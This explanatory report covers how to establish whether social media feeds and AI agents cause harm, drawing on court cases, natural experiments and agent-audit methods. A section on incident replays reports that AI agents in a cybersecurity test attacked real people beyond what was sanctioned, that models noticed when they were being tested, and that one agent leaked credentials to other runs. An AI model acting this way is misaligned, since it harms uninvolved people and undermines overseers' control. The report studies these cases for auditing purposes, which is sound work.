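If a platform raises the number of attacks by 35%, from 100 to 135, it causes 35 of the 135, or 26%. It is more likely than not to have caused a given attack only if it more than doubles the number of attacks. Some US courts have used similar reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals. A platform could therefore cause hundreds of attacks without any victim being able to prove from the statistics alone that it caused theirs, so victims need evidence about their own attacker.

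### Twitter v. Taamneh

The US Supreme Court decided *Twitter v. Taamneh* in May 2023. Relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism, partly because their algorithms had recommended the group's posts.

The court unanimously rejected the claim, reasoning that the algorithms matched all kinds of content with users likely to view it and gave the Islamic State no special treatment. Aiding and abetting requires knowing and substantial help, which the relatives had not alleged. The decision is final, but it concerns what the companies knowingly did. The justices did not examine whether recommendations had recruited anyone, and they left open whether platforms' immunity under Section 230 covers recommendations.

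### The Charleston church shooting

Dylann Roof murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. The daughter of Clementa Pinckney, the church's pastor, sued Meta, alleging that Facebook's algorithms had used Roof's internet history to connect him with communities that made his views more extreme. Meta denies wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*.

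Her lawsuit failed because it directly challenged Facebook's ranking. In February 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred claims about how an algorithm "sorts, arranges, and distributes third-party content", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit Brought by Hate Crime Victim's Child* (2025). MediaPost's *Shooting Victim's Family Asks SCOTUS To Revive Claims Against Meta* reports that the judges added that, even without that immunity, her allegations would not show that Facebook had caused the shooting. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025 without giving a reason, which ended the lawsuit.

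Roof wrote that his views changed after he searched Google for "black on White crime" and found a white supremacist website. Facebook could have influenced him later, but at trial a court would have had to weigh that possibility against his account.

US courts disagree about whether platforms are immune from lawsuits over their recommendations. In 2024 another federal appeals court let a mother sue TikTok for recommending a choking "challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. Goldman reports in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* that TikTok dropped its appeal to the Supreme Court, so the conflict remains.

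### The Buffalo supermarket shooting

Payton Gendron murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022. Survivors and victims' relatives sued several platforms, claiming that addictive design and recommendations of racist content had radicalized him. A trial judge let the suits proceed in 2024, but an appeals court dismissed them by three votes to two in 2025, relying on Section 230 and the First Amendment (Goldman, *Social Media Services Aren’t Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*).

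New York's highest court upheld the dismissal of the Buffalo shooting lawsuits by four votes to three on November 23, 2026 (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). The appeal was about whether Section 230 protects recommendation algorithms (Knight Institute, 2026, *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). For Meta, Google and Reddit, the majority ruled on proximate cause and did not answer that question. It held that even if everything in the complaints was true, the shooting was too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how the companies had designed their platforms. It dismissed the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan under Section 230.

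Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the deciding vote, thought the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies had designed addictive products. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) lists her reasons for dismissing the claims anyway. Gendron had planned the attack in great detail, and she knew of no court that had held provocative content to be the proximate cause of a violent crime. She also worried that if a correlation between social media use and a harmful act were enough, companies could be liable for almost anything their users did.

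The three dissenting judges, who wanted the case to continue, pointed to Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict" and wrote that his mental health had "seriously degraded". This supports the claim that he used the internet compulsively, but is little evidence that ranking made him racist. New York's attorney general concluded in 2022 that 4chan had played a central part in radicalizing him. 4chan does not personalize what users see, and it moves discussions to the top when someone replies. A jury might have concluded that he would have become just as extreme without recommendations from Facebook or YouTube.

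The majority limited its ruling to cases in which addictive features harmed the attacker and not the plaintiffs directly. Users who say a platform harmed them, with no other person's decision to kill in the chain of causation, have had more success in other cases. In Los Angeles, a judge refused to overturn a $6 million verdict that found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*).

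A lawyer for one of the Buffalo families said they were considering their legal options.

### The Kenyan case over Ethiopia

Abrham Meareg and his fellow plaintiffs sued Meta in Kenya, where contractors had moderated posts from Ethiopia. They want the company to set up a $2.4 billion fund for victims, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered there, and that under Facebook's terms complaints belonged in Delaware, Mwananchi reported.

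Judge Lawrence Mugambi rejected both arguments on April 3, 2025. He held that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction over violations by moderators working in Kenya and that the case deserved a full hearing, according to Capital FM. He did not decide whether Facebook had contributed to any death, and no court appears to have ruled on that question by early December 2026.

| Case | Ground of the decision | Status in early December 2026 |
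|---|---|---|
| *Twitter v. Taamneh* | No knowing, substantial help to terrorists | Final |
| Charleston | Immunity, with causation as a second ground | Final |
| Buffalo | Proximate cause for Meta, Google and Reddit; immunity for the others | Dismissed; families considering their options |
| Ethiopia, in Kenya | Jurisdiction only | Waiting for a ruling on the merits |

The three American cases ended before trial, so no jury heard evidence on whether ranking had an effect. Neither Meta's victories nor its defeat in Kenya shows whether its algorithms were harmful.

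### The gravest harms and the missing comparison

A small contribution to a catastrophe can do more harm than a large contribution to lesser crimes. If Facebook had been responsible for 1% of the displacement of 700,000 Rohingya, that would be 7,000 people, more than twice the number of incidents in the first German study. The 1% is hypothetical, and the evidence from Myanmar is compatible with a contribution near zero or one much larger than 1%.

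Investigators go where a massacre has happened. Facebook also spread quickly in countries that had bitter ethnic conflicts but no massacre, and an investigator who looked there might find just as much hatred in people's feeds. Suppose hateful posts surged in 20 countries with bitter ethnic conflicts, and mass killing followed in two. Studying only those two would make a surge look like a reliable warning, even though mass killing followed just one surge in ten. To learn whether ranking raised the risk, investigators would also need to compare the 20 countries with similar ones where the feed worked differently.

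More data from Facebook would help answer the narrower question of whether ranking increased exposure to calls for violence. Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report* quotes the UN mission's recommendation that platforms keep copies of the material they remove and submit to an independent examination. Facebook preserved content from the accounts and pages it removed in 2018, and by August 2020 it had begun giving data to UN investigators. To separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the posts themselves, the investigators would also need records of who saw each post and whether it came from an account that person followed, a friend's share or a recommendation.

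## What these methods offer for auditing AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools over many steps, such as buying goods or changing software. An agent can do harm directly, whereas a feed can contribute to an attack only through what people do after reading it. An agent's developer can log every step, but the log doesn't show what would have happened without the agent. If a shopping agent buys someone a $900 laptop, the log proves that the agent made the purchase, but not that the person would otherwise have spent less.

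Auditors need comparisons like those in the feed studies to find that out. Those studies did not test agents, so the idea that their methods carry over to agents is an inference. But researchers have already used several of the methods on chatbots, writing tools and coding agents.

### Holding back some users at launch

Comparing people who use an agent with people who don't is misleading if the two groups already differ. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that programmers worked in more programming languages after they began using Claude Code, a coding agent. The researchers warn that a programmer may install the agent because she has decided to start a project in an unfamiliar language. The project would then be the reason she took up both the agent and the language.

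They also had to separate the agent's work from the programmer's. When they left out all code that Claude had co-written, about two-thirds of the increase remained. An audit of a shopping agent would likewise need to record which purchases the agent made and which the user made.

A company could avoid the selection problem by withholding the agent from a randomly chosen 1% of users, as Twitter did with its ranked feed in 2016. An employer could randomly choose which teams get an agent first in a rollout like Microsoft's early 2026 introduction of two coding agents, which *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studies. The holdout group has to go without the agent entirely, because if its members only get each update a month late, the comparison measures the effect of the updates, not of the agent.

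### Releasing a tool in one country before another

When a company launches a tool in stages, the places still waiting can serve as a comparison group. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used such a launch on Change.org, a petition website. In October 2023 the site gave everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts petitions, and Australians got it 11 weeks later.

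The researchers compared trends in the four countries, using 65 weeks of earlier petitions as a baseline. They measured the effect of having access to the tool because they could not reliably tell who had used it. They estimated that the tool wrote over half of the petitions by people with access.

The median petition became 54 words (49%) longer, and petitions became more alike. Independent raters judged petitions from people with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive. Yet the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 1.3), so a large improvement is unlikely. An auditor who checked only the quality of the text would have concluded that the tool helped petitioners. For the same reason, auditors of AI agents should measure what happens to users as well as whether the agent completes its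 tasks.

The main comparison relies on a single country, so an event that affected only Australia could distort it. For example, Australians voted in a referendum on an Indigenous advisory body during the 11 weeks. Corpus and colleagues got consistent results when they added New Zealand and India to the comparison.

Change.org had also tested the tool on some users for 26 weeks before the full launch. That test could have been a better experiment than the comparison of countries, but the researchers had to exclude those weeks because they did not know which users had access. For such a test to be useful to outsiders, a company would have to record who got the tool, when they got it and whether they were chosen at random.

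### Collecting a baseline before anyone uses the agent

On X, switching the ranked feed on changed people's opinions, but switching it off did not change them back. If agents also have lasting effects, an experiment that takes an agent away from existing users will miss them. After a shopping agent is removed, for example, the subscriptions it started and the preferred store it saved could remain, and a user who had stopped comparing prices might not start again.

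For example, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared changes in open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor with changes in other projects. Commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, but there was no significant gain in speed after that. The code also became more complex, and that increase lasted.

The study covered projects that started using Cursor but none that stopped. A team that stopped would presumably still have the complex code, so comparing it with current users could miss Cursor's effect on complexity. An audit needs outcome data from before the launch and must follow new users for more than two months.

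Corpus and colleagues could build their baseline retrospectively because Change.org's old petitions were still online. Nobody automatically records what people believe or how carefully they compare prices, so auditors would have to survey people before an agent launches.

### What Italy's ban on ChatGPT could measure

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023 over privacy concerns. The ban is a useful natural experiment because it was sudden. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it.

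During the first two working days, less experienced Italian programmers became about 10% more likely to produce any output on a given day. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though they completed slightly fewer routine tasks. The researchers suggest that inexperienced programmers had been losing time because of ChatGPT's mistakes.

Other analyses of the same ban, however, found that productivity fell. In an earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. That version covered about 8,000 professional users and measured hourly output, while the later one measured whether people produced anything that day. *Beyond Code* (2025) found an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity. When results depend this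 much on the sample and the measure, auditors should choose both before they see the data.

Programmers also still had access to AI during the ban. They could use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard, or reach ChatGPT through a VPN. *Beyond Code* notes that such workarounds shrink the estimated effect. The same happens in a trial when participants abandon their assigned feed.

In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues checked whether Italy's ban on ChatGPT had changed AI use. AI-detection software indicated that Italian financial analysts were using less AI-written text. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. An audit of an AI agent could similarly measure how much people in the comparison group use rival agents.

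### Public logs of outages and updates

Outages are more frequent than bans. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that people traded fewer shares when ChatGPT was down, especially shares of companies that had just been in the news. According to SMU, Cheng's university in Singapore, trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages in 2023.

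*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* compares small investors' trading during ChatGPT outages with their trading at other times, using five-minute intervals. Their trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages. Big news could both overload ChatGPT and change how much people trade, but the result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements. A placebo test found no significant effect.

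Studies like these need accurate outage times. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research that used outages officially reported by OpenAI. Small investors' trades normally followed the signals an AI would draw from the news, but less so during outages.

People can also switch services when one fails, so the effect of an outage at one company may understate how much they rely on AI. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a March 2026 paper that used outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

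A public log for agents would have to record updates as well as outages, because an update can change how an agent behaves without any interruption. For each change, the log should give the time, the new version, the tools the agent may use and the share of users who received it. None of these finance studies makes that recommendation, but it follows from their methods, because outsiders can't compare behaviour before and after a change without knowing when it happened. Even with a perfect log, outages are too short to reveal slow changes in users' opinions.

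### Assigning whole towns or networks

Spillovers can make a randomized holdout misleading. If half the people in a town use a shopping agent that buys the cheapest concert tickets before anyone else can, the other half are left with more expensive tickets, so comparing the two groups would overstate how much money the agent saves.

| Buyers | Average price paid |
|---|---|
| Agent users in a town with the agent | $50 |
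| Other people in the same town | $60 |
| Everyone in a similar town without the agent | $52 |

Comparing users with non-users in the town that has the agent suggests that the agent saves people $10. Comparing that town with the one that doesn't have the agent shows that users save $2 and non-users pay $8 more, so the average price rises by $3. To measure this increase, auditors have to give the agent to some towns and not to others.

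Assigning by town works only if most of the spillover stays inside each town. For an agent that buys from national websites or posts online, auditors would need to assign groups of people who often deal with each other, wherever they live. If the agent raises prices for the whole country, no assignment of towns or groups will leave an unaffected comparison group.

### Rerunning an incident with one fact changed

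An investigator can put an AI agent back into a copy of its earlier situation, change one fact and see whether it acts differently, whereas no one can repeat the events of 2017 in Myanmar with a different Facebook feed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this after an incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test and found that agents had acted against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The most serious was an attack on a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

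In its written reasoning, the model had called the people it attacked simulated. A simple mistake about who was real could therefore have caused the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested that explanation in four steps:

1. They took the running summary of the model's work from just before the attack.
2. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.
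3. They let the model continue, while another system invented the replies from its tools so that nothing reached the internet.
4. They separately asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

With more edits, the model more often answered that an attack would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples, or 12% (95% confidence interval about 3% to 31%).

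So a lack of evidence that the maintainer was real does not explain the attack, but an explicit ban made a large difference. The replay is better evidence than the model's own explanation, which might not give the real reason for its actions. However, the replay doesn't fully settle what role the mistake played, because the model sometimes still called the maintainer simulated after the edits.

A single rerun would not have been enough. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined agents that had tried the same task three times. The same model both succeeded and failed in 515 combinations of model and task, 22.5% of the total. If an agent causes harm in half of its reruns, one harmless rerun after a change is little evidence that the change reduced the harm. An investigator would need about 55 reruns with the change and 55 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harm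 from 50% to 25%.

The agent may also notice that the situation isn't real. In a related test by Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and the team left that model out of the replay results. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had improved. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, describes simulations that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real use, so whether an agent notices depends on the model and the setup.

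Järviniemi and colleagues had the original transcripts and the models' full reasoning, and they worked closely with Anthropic. Other investigators would need similar access, and the developer would have to keep the exact version of the model. A replay also explains only what the agent did. If an agent posts a false rumour and a riot follows, rerunning the agent can't show whether people would have rioted without the post.

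### Opinions, groups of agents and rare harms

Auditors can use a log to prove that an agent sent someone an article, but not that the article changed the person's mind. Researchers can test the effect of short conversations, as AISI did in large experiments on how AI models persuade, published in *Science* in December 2025. The effect of millions of conversations over several years is harder to measure, because there may soon be no unaffected people to use as a comparison group.

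*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) faced this problem when it tested whether ChatGPT had changed the way people talk. The researchers compared the spread of words that ChatGPT favours with the spread of words whose use had followed a similar pattern before ChatGPT's release. They say the main weakness is that ChatGPT may have shifted all language, including the comparison words. They tried to limit this by choosing comparison words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do. An auditor studying political opinions may find nothing that can serve as a similar comparison.

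Agents can also affect each other. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent in the AISI test left its account details in public so that agents in other runs could use them. If the 43 runs had been independent, nine incidents would imply a rate between about 11% and 35%. When agents help each other, the usual formula for that range doesn't apply, and the uncertainty could be greater. Replaying one agent keeps the other agents' messages fixed, so investigators would have to rerun the whole group to see how the others would have responded to a change.

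Rare harms are easier to study when the agent itself commits them, because its developer can search all of its logs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) in which Claude might have had internet access during a cybersecurity test. It found three cases of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems but missed a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no others as serious.

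One search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, and a larger search found four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. The larger search included many transcripts from agents that probably never had internet access, so its rate understates the risk for those that did. Auditors should therefore state which runs a reported rate of harm covers.

Searching logs helps less when a person who used an agent, rather than the agent itself, commits the crime. Testing whether the agent contributed would require a very large experiment, as it would for social media feeds.

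### Rules on access and incident reports

Most of these methods depend on information that companies hold, and researchers have been losing access to it. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool the next year, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026).

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines to give researchers data. The European Commission designates services that 10% of the EU's population visit each month, and enforces the law against them (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot on the list (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, Slaughter and May reports.

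*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) notes that the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the DSA has no category for large AI services. It is unclear how far this classification covers actions ChatGPT takes as an agent. Agents with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU don't meet the DSA's threshold for very large services.

The law also never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this by offering only anonymous totals and ready-made datasets. Totals would be little use for a replay, which needs a record of each step the agent took. Article 40 gives researchers access to data, so they might obtain the results of an existing holdout, but it does not let them require a company to run a new one.

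Designated companies must also assess their own risks every year and pay for an outside audit. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) says that the 2026 reports came out at the end of November and are so long and legalistic that Tech Policy Press built an AI tool to search them. These audits examine a company's safeguards but don't estimate what would have happened without the service.

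Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets separate rules for serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template.

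An amendment published in July 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems (sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter), according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it probably has little effect until those dates because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk were also postponed.

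A separate duty to report serious incidents applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Lawyers and advisers disagree about what the duty covers. OpenAI filed a report after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act did require it but may not cover future incidents. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

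Incident reports suit harms that happen at a particular time and place. If an agent made millions of people slightly more hostile to each other, there might never be an incident to report.

### An audit plan for a news agent

Suppose a company plans to launch an agent that chooses a few news stories for each user every morning, subscribes users to outlets and forwards stories to their friends. The company wants to know whether the agent increases affective polarization. The audit plan below is an illustration with assumed numbers.

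| Part of the audit | Plan |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Access to the agent for a year in 106 randomly chosen towns |
| Main comparison group | People on the waiting list in 106 other towns, where the agent launches a year later |
| Second comparison group | A random fifth of the waiting list in the launch towns, who also wait a year |
| Main outcome | The gap in warmth between a person's own party and the other party |
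| Surveys | Two before the launch, then after 3, 6 and 12 months |
| Sample | 50 people per group in each town who complete the final survey, or 15,900 in total |

The plan uses a waiting list because most people in a town would never use the agent. Suppose that 80% of those on the list use it once they can, and that the smallest effect worth detecting is 0.05 standard deviations among users. That would be about 1.5 degrees if the gap has a standard deviation of 30. The average difference between people with and without access is then 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the number of people needed in each group is

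$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\,(1-r^2)\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is 0.04, $r$ is the correlation between a person's answers before and after the launch, $m$ is the number of people surveyed per town, and $\rho$ measures how similar people in the same town are. The first part gives 9,800 people. Adjusting for earlier answers, with $r$ = 0.8, reduces this to 3,528. Assigning whole towns, with $m$ = 50 and $\rho$ = 0.01, raises it to about 5,260, or 106 towns. If a quarter of participants drop out, the company has to recruit 67 people per group in each town.

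Rival products could distort the comparison, as they did in Italy. If 20% of people in the later towns used another news agent with similar effects, the average difference would shrink to 0.03 and the audit would need 187 towns in each group. The surveys should ask about rival agents from the start.

Comparing future users in the launch towns with people in the later towns measures the effect of access, including what people pick up from each other. Comparing people still waiting in the launch towns with people in the later towns measures the spillover. If those still waiting become more hostile, the likely reason is that they hear from friends who use the agent. The audit could detect a spillover of about 0.04 standard deviations but would probably miss a smaller one.

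The plan so far measures the effect of the whole agent, just as an outage measures the effect of all of Facebook. To measure the effect of how the agent chooses stories, the company could give a random half of those with access a version that ignores predicted clicks. With about 2,650 people in each half, the audit could detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations among users.

The company should register the plan publicly and let outsiders hold the survey data. Otherwise it could drop the study after a bad early result, as Meta did with Project Mercury. It should also publish the date of every update to the agent, because if the agent changes during a year-long trial, the result is an average effect across several versions.

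This audit has far too few participants to measure violence, but police records for whole towns would cover more people. With 50,000 inhabitants per town and 1 offender per 100,000 people a year, each group of towns would have about 53 offenders. That is enough to detect a doubling of hate crime if the towns are otherwise similar, but not a 10% rise. If a user attacked someone, investigators could check which stories the agent had sent and rerun it to find out why it chose them, but they still wouldn't know whether the user would have attacked without those stories.
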